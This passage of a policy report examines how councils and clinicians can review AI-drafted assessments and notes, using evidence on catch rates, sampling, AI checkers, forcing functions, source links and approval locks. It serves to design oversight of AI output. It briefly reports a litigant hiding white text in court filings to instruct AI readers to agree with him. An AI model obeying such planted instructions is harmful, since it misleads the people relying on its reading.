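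The same trial supports Green on abbreviations, and the message simulation supports Green more generally. Even if reviewers are useful, the argument about legitimacy requires only that an organisation approves a tool because someone will check the output, without knowing how well they check it. A supplier can truthfully tell a council that "an officer reviews every draft" whether staff catch 82% of the errors or 27%, so the council learns almost nothing from that statement about the risk to Mr Hall.

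Some review is better than none if a council is going to use the tool anyway, but Green is questioning the earlier decision to use it. The council should make that decision by comparing the errors it estimates will remain after review with those its staff already make without the tool.

### Reviewed drafts against handwritten notes

AI drafts do fairly well on that comparison. In the Seoul study, three senior emergency doctors who had not written any of the notes rated them without knowing how each had been produced. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

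| Quality | Handwritten | AI draft, unedited | AI draft after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The reviewed drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes on every measure, and the doctors produced them in less than half the time. This counts against Green. If reviewed drafts are better than what doctors write unaided, refusing to use the tool because review is imperfect would leave patients with worse notes.

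The table shows that the reviewers' edits made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The reviewers presumably cut some details that the raters would have kept. When the patient had seen at least one specialist, the raters found the unedited draft more useful than the version a doctor had reviewed.

The doctors were probably still right to edit the drafts, because deleting a splint that didn't exist mattered more than losing a few details. An average score gives little weight to a rare, serious error, so a note can score well despite containing one. O'Kane and colleagues also found that average quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety across the studies they reviewed.

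The reviewed drafts' advantage over handwritten notes is also smaller than it first appears. The raters agreed rather poorly about correctness, and each saw the same 50 AI drafts six times, so they may have started to recognise them. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the reviewed drafts were still more useful than the handwritten notes, but the difference in correctness was no longer reliable. Every doctor had also written the notes by hand before editing the drafts, so they already knew the patients' stories, which could have made them both faster and better at spotting mistakes.

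Other evidence suggests that the records staff write themselves are not very good. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which half of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were missing from the written record. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted half of the summaries. Yesil's *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that the drafts reduced the risks to patients after they left hospital.

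In radiology, AI reports do nearly as well as human ones. Yesil (2026), in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads*, describes a comparison of 8,580 chest X-rays in which radiologists accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the human ones. The AI reports missed critical findings in 18.5% of cases, compared with 17.8% for the human reports, a difference of 57 X-rays. The figures come from a review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging, none of which was judged to be at low risk of bias.

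All of these comparisons are medical, and most concern short documents that follow a standard pattern. A hospital discharge note draws on tests and prescriptions already in the patient's record, while a social care assessment depends far more on what one person noticed in someone's home. A tired social worker writing up Mr Hall's visit by hand might easily have forgotten how often his daughter phones, but seems less likely to have left out two falls and the pile of post on the cooker.

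## Deciding how many drafts to review and how many readers each needs

Reviewers miss errors even when they read every draft, so a council has to decide how best to use its limited reading hours. It can have someone read every draft, a sample, or only the drafts selected by a rule or a confidence score, or it can give some drafts to two readers. The law narrows the choice for the imaginary council's 100 monthly eligibility and safeguarding assessments. The UK regulator's draft guidance does not accept spot checks as human involvement in significant decisions, so someone has to consider every assessment. The council has much more choice in how it reviews the 600 meeting notes.

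### What one reader leaves behind

A simple formula gives the number of residual errors, the consequential errors that remain after review:

residual errors = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The error rate here is the share of drafts that contain a consequential error, counting one error per faulty draft. Suppose 5% of the 100 monthly assessments contain such an error and reviewers catch 60% of these errors. Then 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 errors remain each month. Both percentages are invented, though 60% is within the range that the studies described earlier found.

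The formula compares the effect of improving the tool with that of improving the reviewer. Halving the error rate to 2.5% would leave one error, and so would raising the catch rate to 80%. In practice the two rates are linked, because people tend to read less carefully when a tool rarely makes mistakes.

At 15 minutes a reading, the council spends 25 hours catching three errors, or a little over eight hours for each. That is worthwhile if one of them would have left Mr Hall without help for months. Reading everything also means nobody has to guess in advance which drafts are faulty. But spending 15 minutes on each of the council's 1,000 monthly drafts would take 250 hours, more than one and a half full-time jobs, and most of that time would go on notes about rotas. Fifteen minutes is also too short for a close review against a forty-minute recording, so the assessments would take longer still.

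### What a second reader adds

Suppose a second person also reads all 100 assessments and catches 60% of the errors that the first reader missed. The number of remaining errors falls from two to 0.8. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the same calculation for people who each find 70% of the faults in a component. Two would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%.

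These figures hold only if the readers are independent, meaning that the second reader is no more likely to miss an error the first one missed than any other error. Readers are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. In the children's emergency department, for example, clinicians caught 55% of the errors, and most of those they missed were wrongly expanded abbreviations. Equally skilled and careful colleagues reading the same drafts afterwards would have caught only about 38% of the remaining errors.

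If the council's second reader finds only 30% of what the first missed, 1.4 errors remain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for this overlap. They apply it to AI models, but it works equally well for people:

share of errors both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each reader misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the readers miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If each reader misses 40% of errors, 16% get past both when ρ is 0. When ρ is 0.5, 28% do, which is 1.4 of the council's five errors.

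| Arrangement | Reading time a month | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for all 100 assessments | 25 hours | 2.0 |
| An independent second reader for all 100 | 50 hours | 0.8 |
| A second reader for all 100 who finds 30% of what the first missed | 50 hours | 1.4 |
| The same second reader, for the 20 riskiest assessments only | 30 hours | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that the council can identify 20 assessments that contain three of the five errors. A second reading of those 20 takes five hours and catches 0.36 errors on average, or about 14 hours per error caught. A second reading of all 100 takes about 42 hours per error caught.

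The council could also give the extra 15 minutes to the first reader. If doubling the reading time raised their catch rate from 60% to 72%, the result would be the same 1.4 errors for the same 50 hours. Nobody seems to have tested which option works better for AI drafts. A month's trial of each, on similar assessments, would help the council decide.

### Keeping the second reading independent

Cymek tested pairs of readers in two laboratory experiments that imitated mammogram reading. In each, people searched images for rare targets; about 20 worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Neither person in a pair reduced their effort when the second couldn't see the first's marks. When the marks were visible, the second person spent significantly less time searching. Even then, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

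Cymek also describes an earlier experiment with documents, which is closer to the council's work. Readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the earlier checker was less reliable. A respected senior social worker may therefore be the worst person to read first, at least if the next reader knows who that was.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe research in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and primed checks brought no significant benefit. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*,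 a study of children's wards, describes the two-signature process as "performative at best". The wards lacked the time and staff to do it properly, and one nurse saw no point in repeating a check on a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts.

A council can avoid much of this by giving the second reader the source record and the original AI draft, without the first reader's edits, name or verdict. The second reader should record a conclusion before the two discuss the draft. Merging two sets of corrections takes time, but it keeps the second reader from seeing a draft that a colleague has already tidied, which looks more trustworthy than it should.

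It also helps if one reader starts from the draft and the other from the recording, because two readers using the same method tend to miss the same errors.

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping independent double checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to carry them out. For the council, higher-risk situations would include assessments that refuse all support or leave someone in a home where abuse is suspected.

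### Sampling the meeting notes

Each note gets a light review from someone who attended the meeting. To check whether this is enough, the council can have a colleague compare a random sample of notes with the recordings. The chance that a sample of *n* notes contains at least one faulty note is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of all notes that are faulty.

A sample of 60 notes has a 45% chance of including at least one faulty note if 1% of all notes are faulty, and a 95% chance if 5% are. A sample of this size will therefore usually reveal a common problem but often miss a rare one. Even if reviewers find no errors in the 60 notes, about 5% of all notes could still be faulty, which would be 30 of the month's 600.

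Even that is optimistic, because the formula holds only if the reader notices every fault in the sample. If the reader catches 60% of faults, the chance of finding one when 5% of notes are faulty drops from 95% to 84%. Sixty notes with no detected faults would then be compatible with an error rate of about 8%.

Sampling also corrects very little. If six of the 600 notes are faulty, a sample of 60 will contain 0.6 of them on average, leaving 5.4 in the files. The sample is useful for deciding whether the council needs to check the rest.

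Before anyone reads the sample, the council has to decide what counts as a faulty note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial note-writing products and had AI models judge possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. They then judged a sample of the possible errors again, changing only the instruction, and upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. If the council changes its definition between March and April, it could easily mistake the resulting change in the error rate for a change in the tool.

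A simple random sample can also waste most of the reviewers' time. Suppose 60 of the 600 notes record discussions of particular residents, six of those 60 are faulty, and the other 540 notes are fine. A random sample of 60 notes will include only about six of the resident discussions and has about a 45% chance of including a faulty one. If the council instead reads 30 resident discussions and 30 other notes, the chance rises above 95% for the same amount of work.

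Sampling by stratum means dividing the drafts into groups and sampling each separately. The groups might include meetings with an interpreter, recordings with poor sound and notes from teams that have just started using the tool. When combining the results, the council has to weight each group by its share of all drafts. If three of the 30 resident discussions are faulty and none of the other notes are, the estimated overall rate is 1%, not 5% (3 in 60).

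### When to check more

Reviewing 60 notes a month gives a sample of 300 after five months, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty note when only 1% of notes are faulty. But the council can combine the months only if it is still using essentially the same tool in the same way.

Samples taken before a new model version can't be combined with later ones, because they describe a product the council no longer uses. The council may not know that the version has changed, since none of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested gave them a version identifier. A contract can require the supplier to announce changes, and the council can also check for them by periodically running a fixed set of test recordings through the tool.

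The Norwegian local newspaper Fjell-Ljom runs its AI model on its own machine, so the model changes only when staff replace it. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"), the newspaper's editor, Vold (2026), plans a fixed set of journalistic tests that staff can rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the workflow changes. Prompt changes need retesting because changing the prompt alone can multiply omissions, as Asgari and colleagues' experiments showed.

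A new group of users is another reason to check more. If the council starts using the tool in meetings with interpreters, its earlier samples will include no such meetings, so a good record elsewhere is weak evidence about them. The council could check the first 60 notes from the new group, then decide on a sampling rate.

After a complaint, the council should also check recent drafts of the same kind before the supplier deletes the recordings. If Mr Hall's daughter rings to say that she doesn't visit every day, an error has already got past the reviewer and the manager, and other families with the same problem may never have seen their assessments.

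The council also needs a rule for returning to normal checking, or the extra checking will probably fade without anybody deciding to stop it. For the notes, a reasonable rule would be to return to normal after two consecutive samples of 60 with no errors. The error rate would then probably be below about 2.5%, assuming the readers notice the errors.

### Flagging by rule or by confidence

Reading only flagged drafts saves the most time, but readers can't catch errors in drafts that the flag misses. The overall catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that the flag picks out, multiplied by the share of those that readers catch. If the flag picks out 80% of the faulty assessments and readers catch 60% of the errors in them, the overall catch rate is 48%, and 2.6 of the five errors remain. Readers would have to use the time saved to raise their catch rate to 75% to match the 60% they would catch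 by reading every draft.

Fixed rules are the easiest flags to defend. A rule that sends every proposed cut in support for close review takes almost no effort to apply, and anyone can see why it picked a draft. Vold's newspaper also prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever they can do the job. But fixed rules only catch dangers that somebody thought of beforehand. Some of them should also use the council's other records, since the draft may have left out the fact that would trigger them.

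Flagging by confidence looks more flexible. The model scores how sure it is of its output, and people read the drafts with low scores. This can work well for a narrow question. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a trained classifier that labels academic peer reviews as written by a person, written by AI or polished by AI. When it labelled only the 79% of reviews it was most confident about and left the rest for manual review, it was right 94.7% of the time. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so the score helped distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

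Large language models are less dependable on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed models' answers to graduate-level science questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Asking a smaller version of the model to state its confidence was no clear improvement. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), models sorting research abstracts also gave unreliable confidence scores, but the scores improved considerably when a second model criticised the first one's answers.

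A threshold that works for one kind of document may fail for another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that the confidence of all four models was too low for film recommendations and too high for toy recommendations. A council that sets its threshold using meeting notes would have to test it again on care reviews before using it for them.

A more basic problem is that a model can only score what it has written. High confidence scores could be justified for every sentence about Mr Hall even if the draft omitted the falls. It is therefore reasonable to read a draft more carefully when the model's confidence is low, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip one.

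### Using another AI model as the checker

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey in which some UK business leaders said they already use one AI tool to check another. In the same survey, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, so it is easy to see why a low-effort check appeals to them.

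AI checkers can remove many errors when they have something definite to check against. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a system checked AI answers about heart disease against passages from medical guidelines and corrected the answers. There were 284 confirmed hallucinations at the start, and 32 answers were still wrong at the end. But about half of the checker's objections were mistaken, and two checkers agreed only moderately.

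False alarms matter more when a person has to deal with them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested AI agents on radiology tasks, with fixed rules to block dangerous actions. With the rules alone, 19.8% of test cases ended in a high-severity error. Adding one AI checker lowered this to 16.1%, and adding a different one instead lowered it to 18.2%. Only about three in ten of the blocked actions needed to be blocked, and staff who see that many needless warnings may start clicking past them.

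The most relevant test for AI drafts is by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, then measured how often an AI checker gave the faulty note a lower score. Chance would give 50%. Across eight checker setups, the faulty note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Changing the wording or asking the checker several times barely helped.

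The checker found omissions more easily when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones, and cost about five US cents per note. It found only 7% of the omissions when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere. The researchers work for Composo, which runs AI checkers of this kind, so they had little commercial reason to understate the checkers' performance.

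These figures are still a fair reason to add an AI checker to human review. Suppose the two errors left in the council's 100 assessments are both omissions, and the checker flags assessments at the same rates as in the test. It would flag about seven, including an average of 0.7 of the two faulty ones. Rereading seven takes less than two hours. If the rereader finds the error each time, about 1.3 errors remain, slightly fewer than with the human second reader who shares the first one's blind spots and takes 25 hours. The calculation is optimistic, because this version of the checker gives only a score and doesn't name the missing fact. Its threshold also failed on notes from real products until the researchers reset it.

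Because the checker is better at finding unsupported additions than omissions, it could look for the additions, leaving the human reader more time to go through the recording for anything the draft left out. In the simulation with patient messages, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people don't seem to share the checker's weakness.

A checker is much less useful if it shares the drafting model's mistakes, and models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so using better models won't necessarily solve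 the problem. Models acting as judges also overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent models would. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A vote can't help when every model makes the same mistake, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that the usual measure of correlation between pairs of models understates how often that happens.

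Choosing a checker from a different company is sensible but makes little difference. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose inner workings are open to researchers. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checkers each missed 40% of errors, the share missed by both would be 25% at the higher correlation and 22% at the lower, by the formula given earlier. A more accurate checker from the same company could easily be the better choice.

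All of these tests used questions with known answers, and most are easier to score than a care assessment. Their results give a council good reason to keep a human reader even when two models agree. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

### Norwegian newsrooms that check every story

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, uses an AI checker and still has a person check everything. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October it rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.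 VG has a similar rule on human checking for its AI writing aid, according to an account published by OpenAI.

Trattner also asked Bergens Tidende, a regional paper, how long its checks take. Its reporters write 15 to 20 stories a day, and AI produces a short version of each finished story. The development editor estimates that the reporter takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check it, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and the paper knows of no critical mistake published this way.

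These are estimates from people who like the system, and Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund the research centre Trattner directs. If both checks take as long as the editor says they can, together they take about four minutes, as long as writing the summary. Any time saved then depends on whether the editor would have read a human-written version anyway.

Checking every summary works at Bergens Tidende because the summaries are short and the reporter has just written the story. Trattner thinks office workers report spending so much longer on AI output because the person checking it often doesn't already know the right answer and has to find it out. Mr Hall's social worker has the same advantage as the reporter if the check happens soon after the visit.

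## Building review into the workflow

A social worker who checks a draft on the day of the visit can still remember what the person said. Many will intend to do this but get called away to another case, so a council should build the check into its software and working hours. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, and an employer has a lot of control over all three.

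### The European checklist

The main official list of controls is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. EU institutions can use it to assess their own arrangements, but it isn't a formal test of compliance.

The checklist covers systems whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, with extra items for staff who can suspend a system or disregard its output. It doesn't cover plain summaries. But in its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS recommended that organisations treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Mr Hall's manager relies very heavily on the summary, so the council can reasonably apply the checklist to AI drafts too.

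| Checklist item | Fit with AI drafts | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are traceable to their grounds | Good | Link each statement to the source record |
| More than one person checks high-impact decisions | Good for the riskiest assessments | Use an independent second reader |
| Maximum workload per shift | Good | Limit the number of close reviews per day |
| Authority to stop the system | Good | Let reviewers reject a draft and report a pattern |
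| Rotation across tasks | Partial | Rotate managers and second readers, but not the person who made the visit |
| Confidence scores on outputs | Poor | Don't rely on them, because a score can't reflect a fact the draft omits |
| Average reaction time of staff | Poor | Don't reward speed, because a slow review may be a good one |

The checklist doesn't cover locking a document before sign-off or tracking its versions, probably because the EDPS had automated decisions in mind. Nobody edits those the way a social worker edits a draft.

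The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into service until it is fixed. Taken literally, this would rule out most drafting tools. In the children's emergency department trial, for example, clinicians changed 48 of 58 drafts. Rewording clumsy sentences is a normal part of drafting, so it makes more sense to count only consequential errors, and to keep a tool out of service if, say, it invents suicidal thoughts every week.

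### Writing down a view before opening the draft

Mr Hall's social worker could write a few lines straight after the visit: "Unsteady. Two falls this month. Probably not cooking. Needs a morning visit and a second handrail." The software would open the draft only after the social worker had written these notes.

The EDPS suggested in 2025 that organisations could ask for a person's own decision first when the task isn't urgent. Forensic experts have a similar method, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, in which they record their interpretation of the evidence before seeing information that could bias them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends this method for mental health assessments, on the grounds that being aware of one's biases is not enough to correct them.

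A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested what to swap. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

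When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with a forcing step, and 49% if they worked without AI. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. All three forcing steps worked about equally well, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance on the AI most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than those who don't.

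The online participants in the experiment were looking at pictures of meals and had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Social workers may therefore need less forcing than the experiment suggests, and may also gain less from it.

Results with professionals are mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the last two scores could easily be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better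 on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can still abandon a correct one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on pathology experts who made an estimate, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

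The evidence that judging first improves average accuracy is therefore fairly weak. The argument for it is stronger in social care than these experiments suggest. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors and the AI both had the whole case in writing, whereas Mr Hall's social worker also saw unopened post on the cooker. Writing a note before opening the draft puts that observation on file and helps to show that a person considered the case.

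In Everett and colleagues' trial, judging first took about 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, all from the 43 who were supposed to judge first. Some of the six had pasted in the case without their own answer. A council should expect some busy staff to get round this control in a similar way, by typing "see draft" or "no concerns", and could require at least one specific observation from the visit.

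The council should also keep the note away from the drafting tool until the reviewer has compared it with the draft. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's answer was meant to be independent, but it included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. If the tool has the social worker's view before it drafts, its agreement is very weak evidence that the view is right.

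### Questions that send the reviewer to the record

A required sign-off field works better if the answer has to come from the source record. Many forms instead include a question such as "Have you checked this document for accuracy?", and anyone can tick "yes" without opening the document. For Mr Hall's assessment, the field could require the number of falls he or his daughter mentioned and when they came up in the recording. The social worker would enter "two, at 23 minutes" before opening the draft, and could then see that it mentions no falls.

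These fields help reviewers find omissions because reviewers start with the record to fill them in. The software must not fill them in, and the draft should stay closed until the reviewer has finished, or people will copy the answers from it. Each field might take a minute, so a council has time for three or four, covering the facts that most often decide a case. For adult social care, falls, medicines and what family carers can manage would be sensible choices. Some staff will still enter "none" without checking, but a colleague can later compare that answer with the recording, which they couldn't do with a tick.

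General prompts to think harder have less support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step failed, a third had to do both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

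People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, reliably fewer than the group that imagined a failed step but not reliably fewer than the group that clicked "Proceed". After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were about half those of the "Proceed" group. Doing both exercises was no better. Participants found the failed-step question more helpful even though it had the worst raw results, so a council that asks staff which prompt they like could easily choose the wrong one.

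A question about the number of falls may work better than those prompts because, unlike them, it has a right answer. It needs its own trial.

A warning about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

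Half of the advice in this trial was wrong, far more than staff would normally encounter. In everyday use, nearly every light might be green, and reviewers could learn to skim drafts marked green. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can lead people to accept an output hastily. If the council tries the lights, it could show only amber and red warnings and leave the other drafts unmarked.

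### Links back to the recording

Source links let a reviewer click "Mr Hall manages the stairs independently" in the draft and hear him say "on a good day". Otherwise, the reviewer might have to search forty minutes of audio to find that remark.

The evidence for links is indirect but encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link that opens the recording at the right second meets this condition much better than a paragraph about how the model works.

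A link helps only if it leads to something more dependable than the draft. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes *Arbuckle v Tanner* in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. In that case, someone filed AI-generated court transcripts bearing the name and signature of a real transcriber who hadn't made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. The tool's own transcript will likewise contain any transcription errors that reached the draft, so a link to it should also play the audio.

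For written records, the link should open the text that the software read. Hopkins mentions another litigant who used tiny white text in court filings to tell any AI system reading them to agree with his position. A person looking at the page would see only blank space.

Links can also help reviewers find omissions if the software highlights the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the draft cites. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29. If each sentence in the note cited two different sentences from the transcript, 52 would be left uncited, and the reviewer could read those first. The highlighting should catch the daughter's remark about the falls, but it might miss "on a good day" because the draft cites that sentence and leaves out half of it. A close review therefore still requires reading the whole transcript.

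The supplier has to build the links, and the model that makes them can attach the wrong passage. The links also stop working when the supplier deletes the recording, so the system should first copy the passages behind the most important statements into the case file.

Some reviewers will assume a sentence is right because it has a link. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people take explanations as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating each one. The system can record whether the reviewer opened the links, but opening a link doesn't prove that the reviewer listened to it.

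### The corrected petition that stayed on the lawyer's computer

A careful check does no good if the unchecked version goes out. A Florida lawyer said this happened to him, as the state's Fourth District Court of Appeal recounts in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026).

The lawyer petitioned the appeal court on behalf of his client, JMOR Properties, to review an order that a trial judge had made partway through a lawsuit. The petition was "riddled with false citations and arguments", including a case that didn't exist. On 30 June 2026 the court dismissed the petition and ordered him to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

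He replied that AI software normally researches and writes his first draft, and that he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done this and removed all the fake citations, but had then made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft. The court did not decide whether this was true. It held that filing the wrong draft didn't excuse the failure to verify the citations, and on 12 August it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

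The lawyer had also sent the court the petition he said he meant to file. That version left out the law that defeated his argument. Under law settled since at least 1979, the court had no jurisdiction to review an order like this one. Better version control might have kept the fake citations out of court, but it couldn't have supplied the missing cases.

Hopkins concludes that approval should apply to one specific version. The software numbers each saved version, and sign-off applies only to the one the reviewer had open. If anyone changes a word afterwards, the approval lapses. Mr Hall's manager would see only the approved version.

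A release lock works alongside this, keeping the draft in a holding area until a reviewer signs it off. Staff can edit the draft there but can't send it, print it or add it to the case file. Neither control depends on staff staying alert, although a reviewer can still sign without reading. *JMOR* illustrates the need for both controls, but it is one lawyer's account, and there is little research on how many errors they prevent.

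Both controls cause some delay. Correcting a misspelt street name would cancel the approval, so the software should show the reviewer only the change and let them approve it in a few seconds. A safeguarding worker who has to protect someone tonight can't wait for an hour's review, so they should act on what they know and send a short note they have written themselves. The AI draft should stay locked until someone has checked it.

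People will get round a lock inside the drafting tool by copying the text. Newcastle's practitioners, for example, paste the finished text into the case management system, and anyone working that way could paste an unchecked draft instead. The two systems therefore need a direct connection that transfers only approved versions. Staff may also email a draft to a manager "just for information". The manager may well remember an error in it even after the social worker has corrected it, so the council should forbid sending drafts this way and mark every unapproved page as unchecked.

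The system should keep the AI's original draft, because the council will need it later to work out what reviewers changed, but nobody should be able to send it.

### Time that managers can't take back

All of these controls take up reviewers' working hours. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or upsetting decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, also tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, but neither document gives figures.

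Two public programmes show what can happen without such protection. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used a system that compared people's tax and benefit records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers at job centres had the authority to change an algorithm's classification of jobseekers, but they had too much work and too little training to use it well, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

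Neither system drafted documents, and both had other serious faults, so they can't show how much difference more time would have made. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* offers some direct evidence. Time pressure didn't make the experts accept wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The experiment had too few cases for a proper statistical test.

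A council could limit each social worker to three close reviews a day and each manager to six decisions in one sitting. It should schedule review time in the calendar and take staff off phone duty during it. This takes up staff time that the council may have hoped to use for other work. Managers can easily undermine the limit without changing the policy by adding two more families to everybody's caseload.

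Software could also block sign-off until a draft has been open for ten minutes, but a reviewer can leave a draft open without reading it. It is more useful to ask what happened when a review is very short.

Rotation has a more limited use. The EDPS recommends moving staff between tasks so that they don't get used to approving everything. Giving Mr Hall's draft to a different social worker for this reason would be a mistake, because knowing the case seems to help reviewers more than anything else. Rotation suits managers who approve many cases and colleagues who check samples. After an hour of approvals, a manager could switch to supervision meetings, but switching to another pile of drafts would not serve the purpose.

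### Disagreeing with a draft and stopping the tool

Social workers should be able to reject a draft and write the assessment themselves without asking permission. When staff disagree with each other, a named senior colleague should decide. If the social worker thinks Mr Hall needs a morning visit and the manager doesn't, for example, the council shouldn't send a refusal until that colleague has decided. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker like this, including for when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its answer.

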